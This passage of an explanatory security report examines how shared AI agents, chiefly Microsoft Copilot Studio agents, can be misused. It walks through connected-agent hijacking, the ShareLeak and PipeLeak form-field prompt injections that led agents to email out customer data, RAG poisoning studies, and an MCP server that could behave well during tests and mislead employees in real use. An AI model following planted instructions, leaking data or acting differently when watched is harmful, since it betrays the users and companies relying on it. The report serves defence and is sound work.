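| Computer use (preview) | Builder's | Yes |
| Event trigger built on Power Automate | Builder's | No |
| Newer event trigger (preview) | Unclear | Builder can create one that uses the end user's |

The entry for MCP servers is less certain. Copilot Studio adds these servers as connectors, so they should start with the same login. The blog It Ain't Boring (2025) also describes a newly added test server set to end-user credentials, but one blogger's test is weak evidence.

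The newer triggers entered public preview on July 30, 2026, according to a Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio. They can run on the end user's credentials even when the agent works in the background. Existing triggers built on Power Automate continue as before, so older agents won't become safer automatically.

The February post is therefore consistent if "certain tools" means features like computer use, though Microsoft doesn't name them there. Maxwell-Stewart's claim is too broad for ordinary connectors, but he and his colleagues may have been looking at other tools or a different version of the product. He is right that companies have to turn on the restrictions themselves. Unless an administrator does so, builders can choose either login.

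A company also can't tell from the default how an agent logs in if someone built it last year and has since changed it. The company has to check the credentials setting of every tool. It should check again after edits, because co-authors can configure the agent and so can presumably change the setting.

### Bargury's 2024 talk and what has changed

At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, presented fifteen risks in agents built with Copilot Studio. His main character was Jill, a finance employee who built an agent because she was tired of answering the same questions. She meant no harm, and most of the risks came from settings she had no particular reason to question.

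Bargury warned that co-owners could download the files she uploaded, including any hidden data she hadn't noticed. He presented this as a leak, but it would also help someone who wanted to poison the answers. A co-owner could download the travel policy, change one account number and upload a copy that otherwise looked the same.

He also warned about builder login, particularly in agents that let people chat without signing in, because anonymous strangers could then use the builder's access. Copilot Studio could ask the user to confirm a potentially destructive action, but this option was off by default. His list also included builders sharing ownership too widely, with colleagues or with guests from outside the company.

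Some defaults had already improved by the time Bargury spoke. New agents were set up for Teams by default, which limited where people could reach them, although he complained that the interface practically encouraged builders to change this. Microsoft has since begun warning builders who choose "No authentication", both while they design the agent and when they publish it, and administrators can now forbid the choice.

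Co-authors' rights have barely changed. Three months before the conference, Microsoft's *Share your copilot with other users* listed the same rights to edit, share and publish, and it already excluded groups and people outside the organization. Neither that version nor the current one makes clear whether an outsider with a guest account counts as a member of the organization. The sharing instructions don't mention whether co-authors can still download uploaded files, so it is safer for builders to assume that they can.

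The biggest change is that administrators can now forbid builder login. In a notice republished by itelio, Microsoft first announced a preview for August 2025 and a full release that fall. Later notices set the release for October 30, 2025, and then moved it to August 25, 2026. The control is off by default, so a company that hasn't turned it on is as exposed as before.

### Why builders still need a shared login

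Microsoft recommends builder login for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support team's phone number for a postal code. Some of these services have no individual accounts for employees, and there is no benefit in making 400 people sign in to see a forecast.

Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, so a bad edit to his agent couldn't have changed a record there. But it might have shown colleagues support requests they weren't supposed to see, so the decision depends on what the builder can read as well as change.

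Other agents run when no user is there to sign in, such as one that sends out reminders at six in the morning. Microsoft warns that when an administrator blocks builder login, agents that start on a schedule or run in the background fail because they have no credentials. The newer triggers may reduce this problem, but they were still in preview when Microsoft announced them.

Whether users can sign in to an agent's tools also depends on where they chat with it. Microsoft lists Teams, SharePoint and custom websites among the places where they can, but not mobile apps or channels that run through its Azure Bot Service. To reach people through those, a builder needs some kind of shared login, much like the builder of a ChatGPT workspace agent in Slack.

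The block applies to a whole environment or group of environments, so administrators can allow for these differences by separating agents. A company could put agents that people chat with in one environment and forbid builder login there, then keep its scheduled agents in another with fewer co-authors. It should warn staff first, because the block takes effect at once for every existing tool in the environment, including flows, and users will have to sign in to services that didn't previously require them to.

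### Giving the agent its own account

A shared login doesn't have to belong to the builder. When having each user sign in causes trouble, Microsoft suggests using a service principal if the outside service supports one. This serves the same purpose as the service accounts OpenAI recommends. The payroll clerk may have to edit every bank account in the company, but an agent that only answers questions about them can use an identity with read-only access.

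Microsoft has begun to offer a fuller version of this idea. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced agent accounts in October, along with memory and triggers for recurring work. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* explains that a supported agent can have its own Microsoft 365 account, with a directory profile, a place in the organization chart and limited permissions in Teams and Outlook.

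An account like this should make an investigation easier, because the records can show the agent's account instead of an innocent clerk's. It also separates the agent's access from the builder's, which may grow with a promotion. But everyone who uses the agent still shares one set of rights, and a co-author can still change what the agent does with them. If the account can edit payroll records, the travel team's co-author can redirect reimbursements just as before. The clerk would do better to give the account read-only access and keep making the changes by hand.

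## Copilot Studio agents that reuse other agents

A Copilot Studio agent can take requests from other agents as well as from people. At its 2025 Build developer conference, Microsoft announced multi-agent orchestration, which lets agents work together. One of its features, Connected Agents, lets a builder attach an existing agent to another one, so that the second agent can use the first one's knowledge, tools and topics.

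A company that has built an agent to email customers can reuse it in its next agent. Microsoft also suggests splitting up an agent that has more than 30 to 40 tools, topics and other agents to choose from, because it may start to choose badly. In Microsoft's terms, the main agent receives the user's question and can call on connected agents.

### How one agent calls another

Suppose the company with the expenses agent also has a help desk agent that answers questions on many topics, including laptops and leave. The help desk agent's builder has connected the expenses agent to it. An employee asks the help desk agent where to return an unspent travel advance.

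1. The help desk agent's model compares the question with the descriptions of its tools, topics and connected agents, and chooses the expenses agent.
2. It passes on the task and, by default, the conversation so far.
3. The expenses agent works on the task with its own instructions, files and tools.
4. It returns the result to the help desk agent.
5. The help desk agent writes the answer that the employee sees.

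The employee may never learn that a second agent was involved. In its design guidance, Microsoft tells builders to let only the main agent respond to the user, to avoid duplicate or partial replies.

An answer can also lose its citations when an agent returns it to the main agent, which Microsoft lists as a known limitation. In *Copilot Multi-Agent Orchestration*, on a Microsoft support forum, Shewale (2025) told a customer that the main agent typically receives only a summary, often without links to the documents. The employee would then have no link to the travel policy, even if the expenses agent had cited it.

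### Zenity Labs' demonstration

Zenity Labs, which later found AgentForger, examined the feature in 2025. In *Connected Agents*, it reported that new agents accepted connections automatically, so a builder could make an agent available to others without realizing it.

For their demonstration, the researchers made a customer support agent that could send email. The email tool used the builder's login, because customers expect replies to come from the company's support address. The researchers then posed as an attacker with access to the same environment, such as a departing employee who wants to cause trouble. The attacker built a second agent, connected it to the support agent and used that connection to send emails from the company's address.

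The support agent's owner would have had trouble detecting an attack. Copilot Studio has an activity tab that shows an agent's conversations and actions. When the researchers called one agent through another, the call appeared in the calling agent's tab, but the called agent's tab stayed empty. In an attack, the evidence would therefore be in the tab of the attacker's agent. Zenity Labs also found no way within Copilot Studio for owners to see which agents had connected to theirs.

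The post recommends Zenity's own product, which shows these connections. Zenity (2025) had announced in September that its software could block attacks inside Copilot Studio agents. But the demonstration used ordinary settings, so others could repeat it.

### What the attacker needed

Zenity Labs writes that the setting exposes an agent to all other agents in the environment, and that people with "Editor" permission can connect their own agents to it. According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, both agents must be in the same environment, and the one to be connected must be published and allow connections. The builder who makes the connection must own that agent or have been given access to it.

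Under these conditions, one of Zenity Labs' examples wouldn't work as described. In it, a guest user gains access to the company's Microsoft tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds its accounts and data, and can then send email from the official address. The guest would also need permission to build agents in the right environment and access to the support agent.

| What the attacker needed | How a company can prevent it |
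|---|---|
| Permission to build agents in the same environment | Keep important agents in an environment with few builders |
| A published agent that allows connections | Turn off "Let other agents connect to and use this one" |
| Access to that agent | Share it with fewer people |
| An email tool on the builder's login | Have the tool use each person's own login |

Microsoft doesn't specify in these conditions whether a builder needs editing rights to connect to an agent or only permission to chat with it. This matters because an attacker with editing rights could already change the support agent's instructions and publish them, so connecting a second agent would mainly help them avoid leaving a visible change.

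If permission to chat is enough, many more people could carry out the attack. Some of them might be able to get the support agent to send an email just by asking. But that conversation should appear in the support agent's activity tab, and the attacker would have to type each request. A second agent could make the requests automatically and leave the tab empty.

In documentation from February 2026, Microsoft also said that an agent with its own connected agents couldn't serve as a connected agent for another main agent. This limit apparently would have prevented the attacker from connecting to the support agent if the support agent had relied on another agent.

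### The claim about anonymous access

Allowing connections makes an agent available within its environment, but doesn't give it a public web page. Zenity Labs advises companies to assume that any agent with the feature turned on is "accessible to the entire internet anonymously", which overstates what the setting does but is a useful worst case to plan for.

Before an anonymous visitor could send an email through the support agent, somebody with access to the environment would have to connect a second agent to the support agent and then publish the second one without requiring users to sign in. The email tool would also have to work without the visitor's own login, for example by using the builder's. Zenity Labs says that opening the attacker's agent to unauthenticated chat "could amplify the risk", but its post doesn't show an anonymous visitor sending an email.

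Copilot Studio requires authentication by default (Microsoft, 2026), but an attacker who builds their own agent can turn it off unless an administrator has forbidden this. An owner who requires everyone to sign in to the support agent may therefore still have to worry about how somebody else has set up an agent that calls it.

The call may also fail if other users lack access to the connected agent. Microsoft notes that, depending on the authentication setup, a builder might have to share the connected agent with the main agent's users for it to work. In November 2026, Mariano Gomez Bent, a former holder of Microsoft's award for outside experts, examined the documentation for agents on the newer harness in *Works on My Agent*. It states that access to a main agent doesn't automatically include access to its connected agents. A builder can't share an agent with an anonymous visitor, who has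 no account, so the attack might fail on that harness even if the attacker's agent were public.

### A demonstration that became a news story about hackers

On December 30, 2025, several outlets reported that attackers were already using the technique. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit Copilot Studio’s New Connected Agents Feature to Gain Backdoor Access* says they were using it to get into critical business systems. The news site GBHackers ran a similar headline that day, according to a ThreatCluster list of reports. dig.watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* says Zenity Labs reported that attackers were linking rogue agents to trusted systems.

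Zenity Labs didn't report any real attacks. In its post, it presented the misuse of the support agent as a scenario, called the test a proof of concept, and named no victim or criminal group. Someone may have used the technique without Zenity Labs knowing, but its research isn't evidence that anyone did. Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, correctly described the work as proof-of-concept demonstrations.

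Cyber Security News and dig.watch also write that agents can share functions "across environments", but Microsoft requires both Copilot Studio agents to be in the same environment. This mistake could lead a company to think that moving an important agent into its own environment is pointless because agents elsewhere could still connect to it.

Zenity Labs showed that the called agent's activity tab was empty, but not that Microsoft kept no record anywhere. Underhill overstates this finding by saying that standard monitoring and audit mechanisms fail to capture the abuse.

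### Microsoft's default and the records it keeps

Microsoft doesn't seem to have answered Zenity Labs publicly. According to Microsoft's April 2026 instructions, agents still accepted connections from other agents in the same environment by default. A builder can turn this off in the agent's settings, but Microsoft doesn't say whether that disconnects agents already connected.

In its design guidance, Microsoft acknowledges that a connected agent may have access that the main agent lacks. Its example is a main agent that isn't allowed to delete records and a connected agent that is. Microsoft tells builders to treat such a call like any other powerful action and, where it is sensitive, to add checks or ask for the user's consent. This is sensible advice for an honest builder, but in Zenity Labs' scenario the attacker builds the main agent and has no reason to follow the advice. The protection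 therefore has to be in the connected agent or its tools.

Gomez Bent calls this problem a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that has more power than its caller and can be made to use that power for the caller. He examined a demonstration system of his own, in which a main agent passed orders to separate agents for sales, finance and inventory. Copilot Studio's portal showed the same single entry under "Tools" for all three. The exported files showed that each agent could use a different set of functions, so the sales agent couldn't call the finance agent's credit tools.

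A reviewer looking only at the portal would therefore have overestimated what each agent could do. In another system, the same display could hide an important difference between agents, such as one having permission to delete records. Gomez Bent's agents also used the signed-in user's connection for their calls, which limits what a hostile main agent could do through them.

According to Microsoft's guidance, a connected agent has its own transcripts, which identifiers in the usage data typically link to the main agent's. The two accounts can both be true if the transcripts are stored somewhere other than the activity tab. An investigator might then be able to reconstruct the fraudulent emails, but the owner would need to know where to look. Copilot Studio also sends some general records to Microsoft's audit service, though ITWeb's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?*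 notes that investigators have to retrieve the text of conversations separately.

### When the trusted agent gives the false answer

In the attack Zenity Labs describes, the attacker uses a trusted agent without changing it. Someone can also cause harm by altering a connected agent, because every main agent that relies on it passes on the result.

Suppose the invented company's help desk agent, a travel booking agent and a guide agent for new employees all call the expenses agent. An editor of the expenses agent replaces the account number for returned advances and publishes the change. Microsoft says a main agent uses the latest published version of a connected agent, so all three start using the altered version. Nobody has to edit or republish the three agents, and their builders aren't asked to approve anything.

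The expenses agent was already giving its 400 direct users 288 wrong answers a month. Say the three main agents together send it another 600 questions about the account each month. As before, it retrieves the altered passage 80% of the time and repeats the false number in 90% of those cases. The main agents then include the number in 95% of their answers:

600 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 410 more wrong answers a month

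The total rises to about 698, and more than half of these answers come from agents that nobody has tampered with. If the company had shared the expenses agent with only 100 travelling staff to limit the damage, the connections could undo some of that protection, depending on whether the other employees also needed access to the connected agent.

Microsoft's advice on organizing agents could make the false number harder to catch. It recommends giving each connected agent its own knowledge source, because having two agents search the same documents adds nothing. The help desk agent would then have no other copy of the account number that might contradict the false one. Its builder could check its instructions, files and tools and find nothing wrong.

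Once the owner restores the right number and publishes it, all three main agents should use it, just as they used the wrong one. Until then, each main agent's builder can turn the expenses agent off on the "Agents" page without removing it. But someone has to tell the builders about the mistake, and the owner can't see in Copilot Studio which agents have connected. The owner may have to ask every builder in the environment to check that page, which lists the agents their own agent calls.

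A dishonest editor might also be able to use the help desk agent's tools. The help desk agent reads whatever the expenses agent returns, so the editor could make the expenses agent return both the account number and a hidden instruction to, for example, send an email from the help desk's address. This prompt injection might fail if the help desk agent ignored the instruction or had to ask for approval before acting on it.

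The editor also gains information from the conversation history sent with each call. If an employee discusses sick leave with the help desk agent before asking about a travel advance, the expenses agent receives both parts of the conversation. The help desk agent's builder can prevent this by clearing a box labelled "Pass conversation history to this agent".

Zenity Labs didn't demonstrate harm in this direction, and neither Microsoft's documentation nor the press coverage of the research describes a case. The example is inferred from Microsoft's rule about published versions, which makes it very likely that an altered agent would reach the agents that call it. It is less certain how often they would repeat a false number, and the 95% is invented. Microsoft's February 2026 rule on chains would at least stop the change from spreading further, because the help desk agent already has a connected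 agent and so couldn't become one itself.

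## Changing an assistant's answers through its data sources

Some people can change a shared assistant's answers without having access to its settings or appearing in its list of editors. A colleague may be able to edit a SharePoint page that the assistant searches, just as colleagues can edit the Drive files behind a Gem. A customer may fill in a form that an agent processes, and an outside company may run a server that supplies one of the agent's tools.

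Attackers who can edit an assistant's data sources can add a false statement that the model repeats as fact, or hide an instruction that the model follows.

### False statements and hidden instructions

Suppose the expenses assistant searches a SharePoint site that holds the travel policy. An employee who can edit the site could replace the account number for returned advances, or leave it alone and add a line telling the assistant to give out a different one. Colleagues would get the same wrong answer either way, but the two changes work differently.

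A false statement in a data source works when the assistant correctly repeats what the source contains. A hidden instruction works only if the model mistakenly follows text that it should only have read, but it can do more damage because it can direct the assistant to use its tools.

| | False statement | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The policy gives the wrong account number | A line in the policy tells the assistant to email each question to a stranger |
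| Answers affected | Those that draw on the passage | Possibly any answer in a conversation where the assistant has read the passage |
| Can it misuse a tool? | Only indirectly, for instance if the agent copies the number into a payment request | Yes, if the assistant has a suitable tool |
| What could catch it | A comparison with the official record | A filter for commands, or limits on the tools |

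A filter for prompt injection is often a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether a passage contains a command aimed at the assistant. In a travel policy, an order to email every question to a stranger is easier to detect than a wrong account number, because the genuine policy contains the same sentence with a different number. The filter checks only the text, not the finance department's records, so a stricter filter would block the true sentence along with the false one.

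Some planted text falls between the two kinds. In the ConfusedPilot experiments, documents that claimed to take precedence over all others made Copilot ignore legitimate ones. Real policies often contain similar wording because new versions normally replace old ones. A filter that removed every such passage could leave the assistant with only outdated policies.

### Experiments with planted passages

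Researchers have tested the effect of false statements mainly by adding them to large public text collections. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues chose a question and a wrong answer, then wrote passages to plant. The search had to retrieve each passage for that question, and the model had to give the wrong answer after reading it.

In the version of the attack that required no knowledge of how the search system worked, the researchers met the first condition by starting the passage with the question itself. They met the second by having a language model write text that supported the wrong answer.

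In one test, researchers planted five passages for each question in a collection of 2,681,468. In 97% of cases, Google's PaLM 2 model then gave the wrong answer they had chosen.

This result is less surprising than the size of the collection makes it seem. The system gave the model the five passages that best matched the question, and nearly all of them were planted, so the model had little true information to set against the false answer. Millions of passages on other subjects don't protect a question if only a few genuine passages answer it.

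A colleague who tampers with a company's files might plant only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested an attack called CorruptRAG, which adds one passage for each question it targets. In one version, the passage describes the correct answer as outdated, so that the model will give the false answer even if its sources include both. The paper reports that CorruptRAG succeeded more often than earlier attacks.

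*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks did well on standard sets of questions but much worse on expanded versions of them, so a high score in one experiment may not hold in others. None of the defences protected the systems reliably.

A company assistant with a few dozen files differs from these test systems in several ways. The company in the right-hand column is invented.

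| | PoisonedRAG | Expenses assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | About 2.7 million passages | 40 files, or about 400 passages |
| Planted text | Five new passages per question | One new or altered passage |
| Passages the model receives | Five | Up to three from each source |
| Correct answer | A public fact | An internal account number |

The attack might be easier when few passages contain the correct answer, but the collection's small size doesn't by itself make it easier. If the correct account number appears in only one file, a planted passage about returned advances would probably be among the three that Copilot Studio retrieves from that source. The model would then receive both numbers and could answer with either. An employee who can edit the original file can instead replace the correct number, so that the model receives only the false one. PoisonedRAG's attackers couldn't do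 this because they could only add text.

The model may reject a false version of a public fact that it learned during training, but it is very unlikely to have learned a company's internal account number. On the other hand, a person could read all 40 files and compare them with official records, which nobody could do with millions of passages.

The 97% figure therefore can't predict how often the expenses assistant would give a wrong answer. The experiments support only the conclusion that a model will often repeat a false passage when the search returns little else on the subject, which is what happens when someone alters the original file.

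The same differences weaken some defences. *TrustRAG* (2025) first groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspicious groups, because passages planted for the same question tend to resemble one another. It then has the model compare the remaining passages with information from its training. One altered sentence in the travel policy wouldn't form a group, and the model's training wouldn't include the account number needed to check it.

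### ShareLeak and the form field

The security company Capsule Security found that an attacker could take control of a Copilot Studio agent by typing hidden instructions into a SharePoint form that the agent processed. It called the flaw ShareLeak. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a copy of a VentureBeat article on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, describes the attack.

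1. The attacker fills in a public form and writes instructions in a comment field, formatted to look like a message from the system.
2. The submission reaches the agent, and Copilot Studio places the comment directly alongside the agent's own instructions.
3. The model follows the comment instead of its original instructions and looks up customer data in connected SharePoint lists.
4. The agent emails the data to the attacker through Outlook.

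The attacker needed no account at the company. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the agent could take customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

In Capsule's test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still emailed the data out. Data loss prevention, which is supposed to stop sensitive information from leaking, didn't react because the agent was allowed to send email through Outlook.

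Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on December 5 and fixed it on January 15, 2026, three months before the public disclosure. Microsoft made the change on its servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The VentureBeat article describes Capsule's own test, though its headline could suggest that data continued to leak after the fix.

The CVE catalogue, a public register of security flaws, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-21520. The record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft labelled it "Critical". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in January.

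ShareLeak's score includes a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, which fits Capsule's demonstration, where the agent sent data out but didn't alter any stored records. If the agent had also been able to edit a SharePoint list, an instruction in the comment field might have changed a record that other people relied on. This is an inference, as accounts of Capsule's research don't describe such a test.

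Capsule found a similar flaw, which it called PipeLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. This flaw shows more clearly how an outsider's text can reach an employee's conversation. The attacker writes instructions in a public form for potential customers, and Salesforce stores them with the customer's details. When an employee later asks the agent to review that customer, the agent follows the instructions and emails out other customers' records. In the test, the employee saw no sign of this.

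PipeLeak also steals data, but the hidden text remains in a stored record until an employee asks the agent about that record. An attacker could replace the instruction to send an email with one to recommend the customer for a large discount, and the employee might mistake the recommendation for the agent's own assessment.

### What remained possible after the fix

Published accounts don't explain in detail how Microsoft fixed ShareLeak, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt that one fix is enough. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a February 2025 prompt injection attack on Copilot Studio agents and warns against letting anyone trigger an agent. Zenity's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, says Microsoft fixed the problem within two months. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked Zenity's specific attack text. In November 2025,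 Capsule succeeded with an attack through a form field.

Hidden instructions still got past Microsoft's defences in 2026, this time in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, rather than Copilot Studio. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Cato AI Labs used emails to make the assistant retrieve confidential information and send it out. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, because the attack started when Copilot read the email while handling an ordinary request. Microsoft patched all three flaws, the last in November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

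Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, says an agent is open to such theft when it has access to private data, reads text from people the company doesn't trust, and can send information outside the company. Removing any one of these conditions limits what an attacker can steal. The VentureBeat article recommends, for example, letting the agent email only addresses at the company's own domain.

These measures don't prevent false answers, which require neither private data nor an email tool.

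### How Copilot Studio treats suspicious content

The company Pluto Security built test agents and fed them material from different sources to find out how Copilot Studio responds to hostile text. It identified two defences in the model that plans the agent's steps and writes its answer.

In one defence, the assistant ignores text that looks like an instruction, such as a sentence telling it to leave out its disclaimers, and shows the user a security notice about it. The conversation's transcript also records the model's reasoning.

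The other defence responds to signs that a source may be untrustworthy, such as a link or a request to contact someone. The agent gives the material less weight without telling the user. Its answer becomes vaguer and may say that it couldn't retrieve verified information, but the transcript doesn't record why the answer changed.

| Content the agent reads | What the agent does | What the user sees | What the transcript records |
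|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious instruction | Ignores it | A security notice | The model's reasoning |
| A suspicious link or request, with no clear instruction | Gives it less weight | A vaguer answer | No explanation |
| Ordinary-looking text with a link | Uses it | An answer with a clickable link | No warning |

The silent defence could also confuse an honest builder. If the finance team starts collecting returned advances through a new payment page and adds the link to a document, the agent might give a vague answer because it treats the link as suspicious. The builder could not tell from the transcript whether this had happened or the search had failed. Pluto presumably also had to infer this defence from the agent's answers, so its description is less certain than its account of the security notices.

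Neither defence reliably stopped text that read like normal business writing. When Pluto presented a link as part of a policy or a description of a service, the agent put it in its answer. Copilot Studio also turned plain web addresses into clickable links, even on a demo page that anonymous visitors could use. An attacker could therefore use a false policy to send employees to a fake payment page without including an obvious instruction to the model.

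Pluto hasn't published the exact wording of the successful attacks because it is still discussing its findings with Microsoft. Withholding the wording protects customers but makes the results harder for others to check. Pluto also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although it reports that several protections worked well.

The tests covered three sources of text for an agent: web addresses the builder had set it to query, the instructions of a connected agent, and the descriptions of tools on an MCP server. Pluto says in one passage that the visible defence worked across all three, but elsewhere it says it didn't test that defence on a connected agent's instructions. The evidence for the security notices is therefore strongest for web responses and MCP tools.

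Pluto did not run these injection tests on knowledge sources such as SharePoint files. The results make it likely that a plain false statement in a file would pass, since it contains neither an order nor a suspicious link, but they don't measure how often it would.

They may also depend on the model. During the tests, Copilot Studio used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default to plan the agent's work, but builders could choose another model. In a separate test, a smaller model inside one tool refused a hostile request all five times. The main model didn't treat the refusals as a warning and kept relying on what other tools returned.

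Pluto also found that an outside company can change what an agent reads after the builder has checked it. Copilot Studio fetches an MCP server's tool descriptions at the start of every chat, and the model uses them to decide when to call each tool. If the server's operator changes a description, the next chat uses the new version, and the builder isn't notified. The server also receives a label that distinguishes the builder's test chat from real use. A dishonest operator could use this label to behave well during tests and give employees false information.

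An employee who doubts an answer may have trouble finding its source. Microsoft's design adds citations to answers from knowledge sources, but Pluto found that the chat didn't show which sentences came from an MCP tool, a connected agent or a web response. A false sentence from an outside server could appear unmarked next to a correct one from the travel policy.

In Pluto's test, the agent couldn't find a document on a private SharePoint site until the researchers made the site public, even though the agent's builder owned the group behind it. This seems stricter than Microsoft's rule that an agent returns whatever the person asking may read, and the difference may come from how Pluto connected the site. A builder who makes a site public to get an agent working should check whether this also lets more colleagues edit it.

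### When users change records through the assistant

Some assistants can write to the same records they consult, so an ordinary user can change stored data without direct access to it. The security company Tenable demonstrated this danger in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) with a travel agent built in Copilot Studio. For the test, Tenable filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and credit card numbers.

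The agent could create a reservation, look one up by its number and update it. Tenable gave it restrictive instructions and chose a lookup action that returned one record at a time, expecting this to stop customers from seeing each other's bookings. But when the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the lookup three times and returned all three customers' details, including their card numbers.

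The researchers then told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The update action was meant to let customers change their dates or the number of guests, but it also covered the price.

ShareLeak's attacker hid the requests in a form, whereas Tenable's attacker typed them directly into the chat. The result could still outlast the conversation, because the agent changed a record in SharePoint. Pluto found that false information typed into one anonymous chat did not carry over to another, but keeping chats separate doesn't protect a stored record that both can read.

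Tenable did not test what a second user would see after the change. That would depend on which record the user asked about.

| The next person asks about | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Their own, unaltered reservation | None |
| The altered reservation, for example as a member of the travel company's staff | The agent would probably give the price as $0 |
| A reservation that the attacker altered using another customer's number | That customer would get false details |
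| The price of a spa day or private tour | None, unless the attacker could also change the shared price list |

The second row follows fairly directly from how the agent works, since it looks up the stored record. The third requires the agent to let one customer update another's reservation. This is plausible because Tenable showed that the agent let people read each other's records, but Tenable didn't report trying to edit someone else's. It also didn't report changing the prices of optional extras, which the agent kept in its knowledge base.

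The demonstration helps show whether an ordinary user can poison a shared assistant just by chatting with it. This seems unlikely with a custom GPT, because a user's changes to files stay in a separate environment. It is a realistic possibility with an agent that can edit its own source of information, as in the earlier example of a colleague who asks a workspace agent to "correct" the travel policy.

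Instructions are a weak way to limit the agent, because Tenable got around the ones it had written. Tenable recommends restricting updates to particular fields and splitting up the data where necessary. The travel company could let the agent change dates and guest numbers but keep prices in a separate list that the agent can only read.

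## Who reviews, records and reverses changes

Narrow permissions can't stop an editor from making a harmful change that their job allows. To catch such changes, a company needs a second person to check edits, or records that let an investigator find the bad edit, undo it and warn the people it misled.

The following table compares the four main products. "Unknown" means that the evidence doesn't settle the point, so the feature may still exist.

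| | Gems | Custom GPTs | Workspace agents | Copilot Studio agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a second person approve the first version? | Google describes no such step | Only for outside GPTs, if the company requires it | OpenAI describes no such step | Not by default |
| Does a second person approve later edits? | Google describes no such step | OpenAI describes no such step | Only under the company's own rules | Not by default |
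| Can someone restore an earlier version? | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Is there a log of who changed what? | Unknown for edits | Unknown | Yes, on Enterprise and Edu plans | Unknown |
| Is there a record of who received answers? | Partial at best | Yes, on Enterprise and Edu plans | Yes, on Enterprise and Edu plans | Transcripts, kept for 30 days by default |
| Can an administrator withdraw one assistant? | Probably, through Drive | Probably, by taking over ownership | Yes | Yes |

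### Permission to publish is not approval

Copilot Studio has no built-in step where an administrator approves each agent's settings, according to Pluto Security, and builders usually far outnumber administrators. A company can set up a pipeline that requires approval, but a new rule may miss existing agents. Pluto advises companies to check live agents separately after changing a data policy, because the change doesn't automatically recheck them.

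OpenAI lets administrators decide who may publish workspace agents. This reduces the number of people who can publish a bad edit, but anyone with permission can publish their own work. For agents that can write to other systems, OpenAI advises administrators to set rules for review, approval and rollback before offering the agents widely. Editors can ignore those rules unless the product enforces them. At xAI, somebody bypassed the existing review process for Grok's instructions and made the change that led to the "white genocide" answers.

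Approval can also cover only an assistant's first version. OpenAI says the owners of a ChatGPT workspace can restrict employees to outside GPTs that the owners have approved. It doesn't mention a new approval when the builder changes the GPT, so a stranger could submit an accurate version and add a false account number later.

OpenAI has openly made a similar choice in ChatGPT Sites, a feature for publishing websites. The owner has to publish a site the first time and keeps control of restoring old versions, but editors can publish later versions themselves. This is convenient for a team that updates a page every day, but a month later visitors may be reading text the owner never approved.

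### OpenAI's records for workspace agents

OpenAI says that its Compliance API, an interface for exporting records, provides the full configuration of every workspace agent, a log of every change and a trace of what the agent did in each run. OpenAI offers these records to Enterprise and Edu customers.

Companies on the cheaper Business plan get less information. OpenAI says their administrators have been able to view agents' activity and usage in the admin console since May 2026, but it is unclear whether they can see individual questions and answers. Builders on any plan see only how many people have used the agent and how many times it has run, and a false account number wouldn't change either figure.

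Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, has published a list of the fields in OpenAI's records. When someone publishes an agent, the record can include:

- the person's email address and the time
- an identifier for the new version and the number of changes
- a title and description for the release
- a copy of the agent's instructions
- the connected apps, and whether the agent asks for approval before using them

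The last item could help a company look for agents like the one AgentForger created, which had approvals turned off.

Elastic's sample record for a sales team's agent shows a change count of four and the release description "Workflow and connector updates". It identifies the set of files but doesn't include their text, and it has no copy of the instructions, although Elastic lists a field for one. The publisher probably writes the description, in which case a dishonest editor could describe a new account number as a formatting fix.

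Somebody therefore has to compare the versions. OpenAI lets the builder preview an earlier version but doesn't describe a view that marks the differences. Other companies offer one. Gorgias' *Compare and restore previous versions of articles, guidance, and skills* describes a customer service agent whose owners and administrators can see who published each change and when, and compare the old text with the current version.

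A company with OpenAI's records could write a program that compares each new set of instructions with the last one and sends the difference to a colleague. The company should first check that account numbers appear in the records, because OpenAI refers to "sanitized snapshots" of agents and doesn't explain what it removes from them.

The log platform keeps records for 30 days, and OpenAI tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. If a company starts downloading only after a complaint, the relevant records may already be gone.

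### Tracing the false account number

Suppose the expenses assistant is a workspace agent on an Enterprise plan, an editor publishes the false account number, and somebody complains ten days later. An investigator could take these steps, which are inferred from the fields Elastic lists rather than from a procedure OpenAI has published.

1. Search the log for every version published since the number was last known to be right, and note who published each one.
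2. Compare the instructions and files in those versions until the false number appears.
3. Have the builder republish the last good version.
4. List the runs between the bad edit and the correction, with the person who started each one and the question they asked.
5. Search the agent's replies for the false number and warn everyone who received it.

The log may name an employee whose password somebody stole. Elastic's list also covers sign-ins, including the address and location they came from. If the editor normally works in Leeds and the account signed in from another country an hour before the edit, the investigator has reason to suspect an intruder.

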